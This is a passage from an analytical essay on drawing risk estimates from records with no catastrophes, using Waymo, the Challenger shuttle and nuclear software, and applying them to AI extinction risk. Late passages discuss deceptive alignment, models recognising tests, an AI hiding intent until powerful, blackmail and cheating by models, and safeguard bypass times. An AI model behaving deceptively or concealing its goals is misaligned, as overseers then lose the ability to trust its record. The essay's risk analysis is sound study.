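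When events have occurred, the bound is the rate that would give a 5% chance of seeing that few or fewer. The constant rises from 3.0 for no events to 4.7 for one, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. Two deaths therefore raise the required distance from 275 million to about 578 million miles. Even if no other deaths occurred by June, the bound on Waymo's rate was about 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, twice the human rate.

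The figure of 1.09 includes every road death, whoever caused it, so leaving out these two crashes because Waymo was not directly responsible for them would be unfair to human drivers. Deciding which deaths to count can still be awkward. In August 2026, a man died in Dallas after a car struck him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

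The data don't show that Waymo is more dangerous than human drivers either. Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher whom Zipper interviewed, pointed out that two fatal crashes in 127 million miles is a higher rate than the American average of about one death every 80 million miles. But a fleet exactly as safe as the average driver would have two or more deaths over that distance about 47% of the time. Raifman thinks the mileage is too short for a clear conclusion. Waymo agrees that it cannot yet draw statistical conclusions about deaths, and Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, estimates that doing so will take around 2 billion miles.

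Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so the record provides better evidence about them. Waymo's published figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death by June, compared with about 58 for human drivers covering the same distance on similar streets. That is very strong evidence of a lower rate. In three of its five cities, Waymo reports no such crashes and therefore a 100% reduction. The rule of three shows how much those three zeros differ in the strength of evidence they provide.

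| City | Million miles | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | 95% bound, per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

In Los Angeles the bound is well below the human rate. In Atlanta it is above the human rate, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a clean record there 15% of the time. In Austin the result depends on the constant used. With 3.0 the bound is below the human rate, but with 3.7, the constant from a two-sided interval, it is 0.175, just above the human rate. Picking out the cities with zeros is also cherry-picking, since a city where Waymo has driven few enough miles will usually have no crashes. Three crashes in 271 million miles are better evidence of safety than none in 8.6 million.

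Waymo's most impressive zero is for single-vehicle crashes that set off an airbag, of which human drivers would have had 54. With none observed, we can reject any expected number above three, so the data support a reduction of at least 94%, though not the 100% shown on Waymo's page.

These comparisons come from Waymo's own analysis, but an outside study gives them some support. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports the institute's study of about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. It found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police. In Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, but the sample was small.

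These figures combine miles driven by many versions of the software. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, because a bad one could suddenly make the cars much more dangerous. Waymo replies that most of its miles are recent and that splitting the data would weaken the statistics. Both are right, and the conflict is hard to resolve. At 17 million miles a month, Waymo would have to keep its software unchanged for 16 months, without a death, to reach 275 million miles on one version.

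### Twenty-four shuttle flights

Nobody can yet check the bound against the true risk for AI. The Space Shuttle is a rare case where we can do so approximately. It had flown 24 times without losing a crew when Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The day before, the exact 95% bound was 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or 11.7% per flight.

NASA's managers believed the risk was much lower. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, reported that management put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. He observed that at management's figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. NASA would have needed 300,000 successful flights in a row to support that figure from flights alone, which would take more than 800 years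 at one flight a day.

Around the end of the shuttle programme in 2011, NASA analysts modelled the risk of the early flights using what they had since learned about the vehicle, and put it at roughly 1 in 10 per flight. At that level of risk, the chance of 24 successes in a row is 8%, which is unlikely but plausible. At the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 the chance is 79%, and at the managers' 1 in 100,000 it is almost 100%. So before Challenger the flight record was compatible with all three figures, and the managers could not fairly cite it as support for theirs. The loss of Challenger on the 25th flight made the managers' figure hard to believe, because at a risk of 1 in 100,000 the chance of losing a shuttle in 25 flights would have been 1 in 4,000.

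The 11.7% bound came out so close to NASA's later estimate mostly by luck. If the shuttle had been 100 times safer, 24 clean flights would have given the same bound. The calculation also treated flight 25 like the earlier ones, although NASA launched it in much colder weather than any of them.

NASA could not have used a bound of 11.7% to decide whether to believe its engineers or its managers. Testing components separately gives more trials, but adding up their bounds overstates the risk. Suppose a rocket has ten critical parts and each has passed 300 independent tests. Adding ten bounds of 1% gives 10%. But if the parts' failure rates added up to 10%, all 3,000 tests would almost never succeed. The correct joint bound is still about 1%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticizes the rule of three for compounding pessimism in this way, and *The Role of Informative Priors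 in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using outside knowledge instead of relying on cautious bounds. NASA had some available. Feynman noted that a range safety officer had looked at nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, about 1 in 25 of which had failed.

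## Combining the record with what was believed before

NASA could have combined that rocket record with the shuttle's 24 successes to estimate the risk of failure instead of only bounding it. Statisticians often do this by treating prior knowledge as a set of imaginary trials and adding the real ones. Suppose a manager had decided that his knowledge of other rockets was equivalent to 25 shuttle flights with one failure. Adding the 24 real flights without a loss gives one failure in 49, so on the day before the Challenger disaster he would have put the risk at about 2% per flight. That is half his starting figure of 4% and about a sixth of the upper bound.

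He would also have had to decide how much weight to give the other rockets. If he had given their record of about 116 failures in 2,900 flights full weight, the shuttle's clean record would have lowered his estimate only from 4.00% to 3.97%. In general, if prior knowledge is equivalent to having seen *a* failures in *N* trials, then after *n* clean trials the estimated chance of failure on the next one is *a*/(*N* + *n*). The larger *n* is relative to *N*, the more a clean record lowers the estimate.

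### Starting from no knowledge

In the 1770s the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for someone who knows nothing beforehand. If an event has happened on all *n* occasions so far, his *rule of succession* puts the chance that it happens next time at

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession assumes that every chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start, which is equivalent to adding two imaginary trials to the record, one success and one failure. Laplace applied it to 5,000 years of sunrises and got odds of about 1.8 million to one that the Sun would rise the next day. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* points out that we know how the Sun works, and that even Laplace should perhaps have given extra weight to the possibility that it always rises. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, notes that Venn, Keynes and many others ridiculed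 the rule.

Applied to AI, Laplace's rule implies that after four years without extinction, the chance of a fifth such year is 5/6, so the chance of extinction next year is 17%. The figure is so high because the rule started by putting the risk for ChatGPT's first year at 50%. The result also depends on the unit of time. If we count 48 months without extinction instead of four years, the chance of extinction in the next 12 months is 20%. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, suggest a version that removes this dependence. If an event has not happened in *n* years, the chance that it happens in the next *m* years is *m*/(*n* + *m*), which is 20% here in any unit.

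Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, had already reached the same formula for computer programs. They asked what an engineer can conclude when a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, if it fails at a constant but unknown rate λ. An engineer who gives every λ equal weight beforehand will give it the weight *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀) afterwards. The program survives another *t* hours with probability e^(−λ*t*), and averaging that over all values of λ gives

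chance of surviving another *t* hours = *t*₀ / (*t* + *t*₀)

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is 1/2, so however long the program has run without failure, the engineer should give it even odds of running that long again. Critical systems in civil aircraft are supposed to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. To have even odds of a billion hours without a failure, an engineer who starts from ignorance would first have to observe a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years. By the same formula, four years of chatbots without extinction imply an even chance of extinction before the end of 2030. Few people believe this, because most already have some view of how likely extinction is.

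### A thousand hours of testing and a million-hour claim

Littlewood and Strigini admit that their ignorant engineer is unrealistic, so they also consider one with real prior beliefs. These are worth *a* failures in *b* hours, which changes the formula to

chance of surviving another *t* hours = ((*b* + *t*₀) / (*b* + *t*₀ + *t*))^*a*

Suppose a customer needs a program with even odds of running for a million hours without failing, and an engineer has tested it for a thousand hours without a failure. Two numbers, *a* and *b*, describe her beliefs about the program before the test. If *a* = 0.11 and *b* = 837, the test raises her estimate of its chance of lasting a million hours from 45.8% to 50%, which meets the requirement. If *a* = 0.5 and *b* is chosen so that she again ends at 50%, she must have started at 49.9%. The test can bring her to 50% essentially only if she was already close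 to it.

This result is less general than it looks, because it depends on the smooth family of priors used to derive it. Suppose instead that the engineer thinks there are only two possibilities: a 10% chance that the program is excellent and fails once in 10 million hours, and a 90% chance that it has a gross fault and fails about once in 100 hours. Before testing, she gives it a 9% chance of running for a million hours without failing. A program with the gross fault would almost never survive a thousand hours, so if this one does, she becomes over 90% confident that it will last a million. A short clean record can therefore raise confidence a great deal, provided that a bad program would have failed quickly. But she needs good grounds for ruling out everything in between, such as a program that fails once in 50,000 hours, and for complex software she rarely has them.

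### Three kinds of ignorance

Someone who wants to avoid putting her own opinions into the calculation may look for a "noninformative" prior, one that represents having no opinion. Statisticians have proposed several. With plenty of data they usually give almost the same answer, but with zero events they don't. This is what they give for AI after four clean years:

| Prior | Imaginary trials | Chance of extinction in the fifth year |
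|---|---|---|
| Uniform (Laplace's) | 1 failure in 2 | 17% |
| Jeffreys | half a failure in 1 | 10% |
| Limiting case with no imaginary trials | none | 0% |

In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback show the same thing with a medical example. Radiologists have used an old contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. They try a new one on 167 patients, and none has a serious reaction. The new agent's risk has a 95% chance of being below some limit, and that limit ranges from almost zero to 1.8% depending on which noninformative prior is used. With only ten patients, the limit could be as high as 24%. All these priors also put half their weight on a risk above 50%, which no radiologist would believe of a new drug.

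They are equally critical of choosing a high figure out of caution, because a high figure is not always cautious. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. About one baby in 250,000 has the disorder she tested positive for, so the chance that Casey had it depended on how often the test gives false positives. The rule of three puts that rate at no more than 1 in 4,300. Using this bound as the rate gives Casey only about a 2% chance of having the disorder, because overstating the false-positive rate makes real illness look less likely. Winkler and colleagues instead used what medical experts knew about the test. They started with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, which the 13,000 negatives reduced to 1 in 14,000. This gave Casey about a 5% chance of having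 the disorder. They conclude that it is better to be candid than conservative, by which they mean using everything one knows and reporting the full range of uncertainty.

Candour has a problem too, because many different priors can fit the same judgements. In their contrast agent example, a doctor makes two judgements about the new agent. Her best guess is that its risk equals the old agent's, 0.15%, and she is 95% sure that it is below 0.75%. They fit a smooth curve to those judgements, and after 167 patients come to no harm, her estimate falls to 0.022%. Another prior that fits both judgements puts a 5% chance on a risk of 0.75% and a 95% chance on a risk of about 0.12%. With that prior, her estimate after the same 167 patients is 0.13%, six times as high. The doctor never chose between these priors, and most of the fall to 0.022% came from the shape of a curve that a statistician picked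 for convenience.

### Stating only what one can defend

*Conservative Bayesian inference* deals with this by asking the assessor only for the few beliefs she can defend, then finding the prior consistent with them that gives the worst result. Its inventors had in mind Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor. In the early 1990s, experts could not agree that the software in the reactor's main protection system would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, and regulators eventually accepted a claim of one in 1,000. At one stage the reasoning seemed to be that if people were reasonably confident of the stronger claim, they could treat the weaker one as certain.

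Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), worked out when such reasoning is sound. Suppose an expert says only that she has a doubt of *x* that the chance of failure is below *y*. In the worst case, the chance of failure is exactly *y* if she is right and 1 if she is wrong. Her overall chance of failure is then

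*x* + *y* − *xy*

To claim a failure chance of one in 1,000 on this basis, an expert would need to be 99.91% confident that the chance is below one in 10,000, and few experts could honestly say that. Even a little testing can lower the figure she can claim a lot. An expert who is 99% confident that the chance of failure is below 0.0005 can claim only about 0.0105 before any tests, but 0.00057 after 50 demands without a failure. The figure falls because a system that always fails could not have passed even one demand, so the worst case is much milder after testing.

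Her estimate never falls below 0.0005, however many demands the system handles without failing, because she said nothing about lower values. Bishop and colleagues suggest that she may also be willing to give some probability to the system having no faults. That probability, however small, approaches 1 as the clean record gets longer, so her estimate can keep falling.

To apply this to AI, suppose an assessor will say only that she is 90% confident that the yearly risk of extinction is at most 0.1%. Her worst-case estimate for the coming year is about 10% before there is any record, and about 1% after four years without extinction. Most of this tenfold fall comes from ruling out near-certain extinction in the first year, which nobody had forecast, so it is less impressive than it sounds.

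### How many miles a prior is worth

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied the method to driverless cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. In their example, engineers aim for a death rate a hundred times lower than that of human drivers, and before road testing they are 90% confident that they have achieved it. They then need 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. If they are only 10% confident at the start, they need 476 million. Kalra and Paddock's calculation, which uses no prior knowledge, requires 275 million.

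The figures come from comparing odds. The worst prior puts the engineers' 10% doubt on cars slightly more dangerous than human drivers, because those are the hardest to tell apart from acceptable ones. The odds that the cars are safe enough start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1. Cars that met the goal would almost certainly drive 69 million miles without killing anyone, while cars as dangerous as human drivers would do so about 47% of the time. The ratio of these two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, is about 2.1, which is just enough. If the odds started at 1 to 9, the engineers would need a ratio of 171.

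A strong prior helps less once people have died. After two deaths, the same engineers would need about 3 billion miles, compared with 578 million for someone with no prior. The method's worst case is now that any cars meeting the goal are practically perfect, which makes two deaths very strong evidence that these cars don't meet it. The strength of that evidence depends on the lowest death rate the engineers consider possible. Zhao and colleagues set it at one per 10^15 miles. Raising it to one per 10 billion miles would cut the requirement to about 940 million miles, so even this method can depend on a number that nobody knows well.

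They also offer a way to handle software updates, which Koopman thinks should reset the count of miles to zero. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the engineers are certain that the new version is no more dangerous, it needs no further miles. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million, and if they are 80% sure, about 170 million. The last figure is more than the old version needed from scratch, because the engineers had been 90% confident that the old version met its goal and have made no claim that strong about the new one.

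The worst-case prior depends on the question, so an assessor who asks about the average death rate instead of the chance of beating human drivers has to repeat the search. She may also be unsure what kinds of failure are in the record. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) shows how to take the worst case over those possibilities too. None of this justifies the 90% she started with. For cars, support for that figure might come from a simple emergency-stop system that engineers can verify separately, but for AI and extinction it would have to come mostly from theory and expert opinion.

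### Three theories and four clean years

People who disagree about AI risk usually disagree about a theory, and a clean record bears on theories through the likelihood ratio. Consider three, with extinction as the event, and leave aside for now whether survivors could have seen any other record. On the first, AI has a constant 10% chance of killing everyone each year. On the second, the chance is a constant 0.1%. The third holds that there is no danger at all until AI passes some level of capability that it has not yet reached, and great danger after that. Someone who began by finding them equally plausible would update like this:

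| Theory | Chance of four clean years | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every year | 0.656 | 33% | 25% |
| 0.1% every year | 0.996 | 33% | 38% |
| Danger only above a threshold | 1 | 33% | 38% |

The likelihood ratio between the first two theories is about 1.5 (0.996/0.656), so someone who initially thought them equally likely would now favour the low-risk theory by about 60 to 40. It would take about 29 years without a catastrophe to reach a ratio of 20, the ratio the inspector got from testing 300 parachutes. Few people hold the first theory, since most pessimists don't think the danger is evenly spread.

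The threshold theory has more prominent supporters. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish sharply between the time before AI can kill us all, when engineers can still correct their mistakes, and the time after, when any attempt to kill us would succeed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, holds a milder view. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes him as writing that problems seem particularly likely once AI systems become more powerful than humans, because they then have far more ways to act, including by deceiving people.

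Four years without a catastrophe cannot count against the threshold theory, because it predicts them with certainty. In the table it gains a little probability at the expense of the first theory. The low-risk theory gains almost exactly as much, so the record provides almost no evidence for choosing between the threshold and low-risk theories, which are the two that people mostly argue about.

An estimate for next year also depends on the chance that AI will pass the threshold. Suppose this is 5%, and the chance of extinction that year if it does is 50%, so the threshold theory implies a 2.5% risk. Averaged over the three theories, the estimate was 4.2% before the clean record and is 3.5% after it. One year's news about capabilities could easily raise the estimate by more than the whole record lowered it. For example, if new models made the reader think the chance of passing the threshold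 was 10% instead of 5%, her estimate would rise from 3.5% to 4.4%.

### Testing a theory that the record cannot touch

Critics consider this immunity a serious defect. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the reasoning of the investor Marc Andreessen, who holds that claims without testable predictions are religious speculation and that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares, after seeing new evidence, always find it compatible with their theory. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee that AI with today's command of language would be easy to make friendly.

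The threshold theory is falsifiable in principle. If AI systems clearly passed the threshold and then ran freely for ten years without harming anyone, few people would still believe it. But nobody who takes the theory seriously wants to run that test, and its result would come too late to serve as a warning. The theory can become unfalsifiable in practice if its supporters raise the threshold each time a more capable model turns out to be harmless. They can prevent this by specifying in advance what an AI above the threshold would be able to do.

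Being hard to test doesn't make a theory false, either. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) studied the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true. They argue that any model realistic enough to test the arguments for it would have to be very complicated, so current scientific methods might be unable to show whether the danger is real. That is equally a reason to be less confident in the hypothesis and in its denial.

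The best reply to the complaint is that supporters should test the theory on its other predictions. Besides a threshold, Yudkowsky and Soares's theory includes alien drives, for which they cite behaviour such as blackmail and cheating. How strong this evidence is depends on which rival theory it is compared with. Suppose there was a 90% chance of seeing such behaviour by now if their theory was true, and a 30% chance if it was easy to make AI nice. The likelihood ratio would be 3, about twice the ratio that four years without a catastrophe provide between yearly risks of 0.1% and 10%. But Barnett and colleagues think the behaviour points to human drives. If a theory of human drives also gave a 90% chance, the ratio between it and the theory of alien drives would be 1. To distinguish those two theories, researchers would have to find harmful behaviour that is not recognizably human, or show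 that they had looked hard and found none.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works on alignment, proposed another test in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). He calls the threshold view "anti empirical" because its supporters can dismiss any success as coming from before the threshold. He expects capabilities to grow continuously, and thinks that if AI systems had a growing tendency to pursue their own goals covertly, people would see increasingly large failures long before one that killed everyone. A commenter replied that even if progress is gradual, engineers must still move from conditions where they can learn from failures to conditions where nobody would survive one. Another argued that revealing itself early would be an obviously poor strategy for an AI that wants power, so a capable one would not do it.

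The two sides expect different things from the next few generations of models. Barak expects a serious problem to produce visible warnings that get worse. The other side thinks warnings might become rarer as models get better at hiding, which would look the same as safety. More years without visible warnings would therefore be good evidence for Barak's view only if researchers could show that the models were not hiding anything.

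Barak also asked what evidence from current AI would change his critics' expectations. One answer was near-zero failure rates in safety tests, on tasks the models are capable of doing properly. Another was a complete human understanding of GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model from 2019, though the person who suggested it said it probably wouldn't change their overall view. The first is more useful because evaluators can measure failure rates on every new model without waiting for a catastrophe.

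## Checking whether the next AI systems resemble the past ones

Most of the calculations so far rely on the *constant-risk assumption*, that the hazard rate was the same throughout the record and will stay the same. The assumption suits a factory that makes the same parachute every day. AI companies replace their products every few months, so anyone who applies it to AI has to check it using evidence other than the clean record.

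A record with no catastrophes provides some evidence about the total hazard over the period, but none about whether the hazard was rising. Suppose the expected number of catastrophes was 0.0375 in each of the past four years. The total is 0.15, and the chance of seeing no catastrophes was 86%. Both figures are the same if the yearly numbers were instead 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08. But next year's risk is 3.7% in the first case, if the yearly figure stays constant, and 15% in the second, if the doubling continues.

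### A hazard that doubles every year

If the hazard doubles every year, the first four years contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units, or 15 in total, and the fifth contributes 16. The coming year always contains more danger than all the earlier years combined. The rule of three allows up to three expected events over the whole record, or 0.2 per unit, so the fifth year could have up to 3.2 expected events. At that upper limit, the chance of at least one event in the fifth year is 1 − e^(−3.2), or 96%, compared with 53% if the hazard is constant.

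We can also express the old record as an equivalent number of years at next year's hazard. The upper bound on next year's expected events is three divided by that number.

| Hazard from year to year | Worth of four clean years, in years at next year's hazard | Bound for the fifth year | Bound for the eleventh year, after ten clean ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | 30 | 10% | 0.15% |
| Stays constant | 4 | 53% | 26% |
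| Rises by half | 1.6 | 85% | 78% |
| Doubles | 0.94 | 96% | 95% |

If the hazard doubles every year, the upper bound on the risk stays at about 95% even after a century without a catastrophe, so that record can't be a reason for thinking the risk is low. The risk could still be low, since a hazard that started at one in a million would be only 16 in a million in the fifth year.

### What has changed since 2022

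Measurements of the likely causes of a catastrophe give some idea of which row of the table to use. Capability is the best measured of these causes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times how long people take to complete a set of software tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), that length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, which is almost a sevenfold increase each year. If the hazard grew in proportion to this length, next year alone would contain about six times as much danger as the whole record so far.

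Nobody has shown that danger is proportional to task length, and the measure leaves a lot out. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Still, the differences between successive models are large. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Anthropic's Fable 5 to speed up a training script took about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with its older Opus 4.6. The pace may be increasing too. METR estimates that Anthropic's benchmark scores have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though it is unsure why, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

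Models have also gained more users and more access to tools. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users in February 2025 and 800 million that October. In November 2024, Anthropic launched a standard for connecting models to outside software, and about a year later the company counted more than 10,000 public servers using it.

One case provides evidence about both autonomy and attackers' skill. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its Claude models against about 30 organizations. The AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in only for a few decisions.

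Some safeguards have become stronger and others weaker. Britain's AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart. Its experts took ten minutes to bypass the first model's protections against biological misuse and more than seven hours to bypass the second's. But cuts to US Central Command's civilian-harm team before the Minab strike weakened another safeguard.

These trends make a constant hazard unlikely, but the hazard could be rising or falling. It could fall because a more capable model misunderstands fewer instructions, and because a billion users will find faults that a million would miss.

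### Why the hazard might fall

Risks often fall as people learn. NASA analysts put the risk of early shuttle flights at about 1 in 10 and the risk of the last ones at about 1 in 90. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to learn to manage AI too. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they think people can avoid giving AI systems enough power to cause a catastrophe.

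Narayanan and Kapoor expect market pressure to prevent much of the unsafe deployment of AI, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Their example is driverless cars. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety, and Uber had to sell it. Cruise was more aggressive than Waymo and lost its licence, while Waymo, the most cautious of the three, now leads. Where companies can make others bear the harm from accidents, as steamboat and mine owners once did, Narayanan and Kapoor want regulators to step in.

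They also argue that a system has to perform well in less critical work before anyone trusts it with more critical work. For example, if a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it make important decisions.

This is a good argument about ordinary accidents, which are frequent and easy to trace to a product. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that it worked badly for social media, where harm is hard to trace and regulators were slow. They leave out military AI, so the Minab strike isn't evidence against their argument, but the argument also gives no reason for optimism about future strikes like it. The shuttle became safer partly because engineers studied the accidents that killed two crews, and nobody would be left to do the same after human extinction.

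Misuse needs a separate argument, because attackers don't have to wait for organizations to adapt. Kapoor and Narayanan say in a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that the risk depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. Software has been better than people at finding security holes for years, and defenders benefited because they had the same tools as attackers and better access to their own systems. But Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI might upset the balance, as the first internet worms did when teenagers could bring down major websites. They add that models anyone can download are only months behind the best models.

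The hazard is falling only if harm per use is falling faster than use is growing. If use doubles in a year and harm per use drops by 30%, total harm still rises by 40%. Checking the trend requires counting smaller failures the same way every year. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the AI Incident Database draws on news reports, so its count depends partly on what journalists find interesting. California's yearly totals of safety incidents, which start in 2027, could be a better measure if developers report consistently. Narayanan and Kapoor would also watch how quickly people adopt AI for consequential tasks, since rapid adoption could leave regulators too far behind to intervene.

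Even a steady decline in small failures would be weak evidence about large ones. Zhao and colleagues warn developers of driverless cars against basing safety claims on the trend in how often human drivers have to take over. Engineers tend to fix common faults first, which can greatly improve the trend while leaving a rare, deadly fault untouched.

### Replacing a system with one that should be better

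Developers usually believe that a new model is safer than the one it replaces. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how much such a belief is worth. They consider a safety system, such as one that shuts down a nuclear reactor, and a replacement that has the same requirements and works in the same environment. Let *p* be the old system's chance of failing when it has to act, and let *c* be an engineer's confidence that the new one is no worse. The worst case has the same form as in Bishop and colleagues' formula, with 1 − *c* as her doubt:

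*cp* + (1 − *c*)

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a new system is no worse than an old one that fails once in 1,000 demands. In the worst case, the probability that the new system fails on a given demand is about 10%, or 100 times the old rate. Nearly all of that comes from the 10% chance that she is wrong, since the new system could then fail on every demand, so an even better old record would barely lower it. If she were certain, she could claim a rate of 1 in 1,000 but no lower, because she would know only that the new system is no worse than the old one.

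Testing the new system itself helps much more. Suppose she is 90% confident that the new system is no worse than the old one, and 99% confident that the old one fails at most once in 1,000 demands. Her worst-case probability that the new system fails on its next demand starts at 11%. It falls to 0.5% after ten demands without a failure and to just over 0.1% after a thousand.

Littlewood and colleagues prove that it is too optimistic for an assessor to use what she learned from the old system's record as her prior for the new system, even if she is certain that the new one is no worse. In one of their examples, she expects the old system to fail about once in 1,000 demands, and the new one then handles 100,000 without failing. Using that prior gives a failure rate of 9 in a million, while the worst case is 26 in a million. The rates differ because an improvement can turn a terrible system,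 which the tests would have exposed, into a merely bad one that may pass them.

A longer record from the old system can even count against the new one. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) gives formulas that show this for driverless cars. In its example, engineers want to be 95% confident that a new version is at least as safe as human drivers, whose death rate is about one per 100 million miles. They are already 90% confident that each version is 100 times safer than human drivers, and 95% confident that the new version is at least as safe as the old one.

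| Old version's miles without a death | Miles without a death that the new version needs |
|---|---|
| No old version | 76 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

Ten billion miles without a death suggest that the old version was practically perfect. The engineers have said nothing to rule out that its successor is dangerous, so the worst case assigns their remaining doubt to that combination. Most engineers would consider it unlikely, but they have to state and defend that belief to benefit from it.

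The international safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako and colleagues think this wastes evidence, because small changes rarely make a system much less reliable. Applying the standard's rule to AI would mean restarting the record with every release. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. If a version has been in use for that long without a catastrophe, and no other evidence counts, the upper bound on the chance of a catastrophe in its next two and a half months is 95%.

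Restarting the record for each new model may be too strict, but AI doesn't meet the conditions Littlewood and colleagues set for using the old record. Developers build new models to do things the old ones couldn't, and customers then give the new models different work.

### A system that behaves well until conditions change

In June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket flew with guidance software from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, so one number became too large for the program to store. The main and backup units ran the same program, and both shut down. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch. Littlewood and colleagues use this failure as an example of a mistaken belief that a new environment is no harder than the old one. Their mathematics for comparing two systems in one environment also applies to one system in two environments.

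Even in an unchanged environment, failures may come in long runs. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, describe such a system with two numbers: the chance *x* that it fails on any given demand, and the chance λ that another failure follows a failure. Its chance of handling *n* demands in a row is

(1 − *x*) × (1 − (1 − λ)*x*/(1 − *x*))^(*n* − 1)

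When failures are independent, λ equals *x* and this reduces to (1 − *x*)^*n*. A system that fails on 10% of demands would then have practically no chance of getting through 1,000 without a failure. But if its failures come in runs averaging 10,000 (λ = 0.9999), with about 90,000 successes between runs, the chance is 89%. Half a million successes in a row would be strong evidence that a system does not fail in this way, because a run of failures would almost certainly have started by then.

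A record without catastrophes, however long, can't show that AI systems are safe under a dangerous condition that has never arisen. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI systems have a fault that would cause a catastrophe whenever some condition occurs. If the condition occurs on one day in 1,000, four years without a catastrophe reduce the 5% to 1.2%. If it occurs on one day in 10,000, they reduce it only to 4.3%. If it cannot occur until AI is more capable, as in the threshold theory, the 5% doesn't change.

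An AI system might also behave well during testing and early use, then turn harmful once it is powerful enough to succeed. This possibility is called *deceptive alignment*. Requiring the system to prove itself in less critical work gives no protection, because it would do that work well, and some models already recognize tests. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, noting that developers can examine a model's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception, and put defences outside the model, such as limits on what it can access. This is a much better reply than pointing to good behaviour, since a deceptive system and an honest one would have the same clean record. Its strength depends on how well those methods work on models more capable than today's.

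### How much of the old exposure to keep

An assessor can weight each past year by its hazard as a fraction of next year's, which is a compromise between restarting the record and keeping all of it. If she counts each of the last two years as half a year and each of the two before that as a tenth of a year, her four years count as 1.2 years, and the bound for next year is 92%. Six questions help to set the weights.

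1. What would cause the catastrophe, and how much of that cause was present each year? Years of ordinary chatbot use are good evidence about bad answers to ordinary questions. They contain almost no exposure to a danger that requires an AI to work unsupervised for a week.
2. What did the developers change? Salako and colleagues have high confidence in an improvement when engineers add an independent safety monitor to an unchanged system, because the new system should then fail only where the old one would have. Fixing known faults is a little less certain, since repairs sometimes introduce new faults. A newly trained model may fail in places where the old one didn't.
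3. Were the old conditions at least as hard as the new ones will be? A record from deliberately stressful tests can carry over to easier use. AI is mostly going the other way, towards harder work with more access.
4. How often have similar replacements made things worse? That frequency is the best starting point for the engineer's doubt, 1 − *c*.
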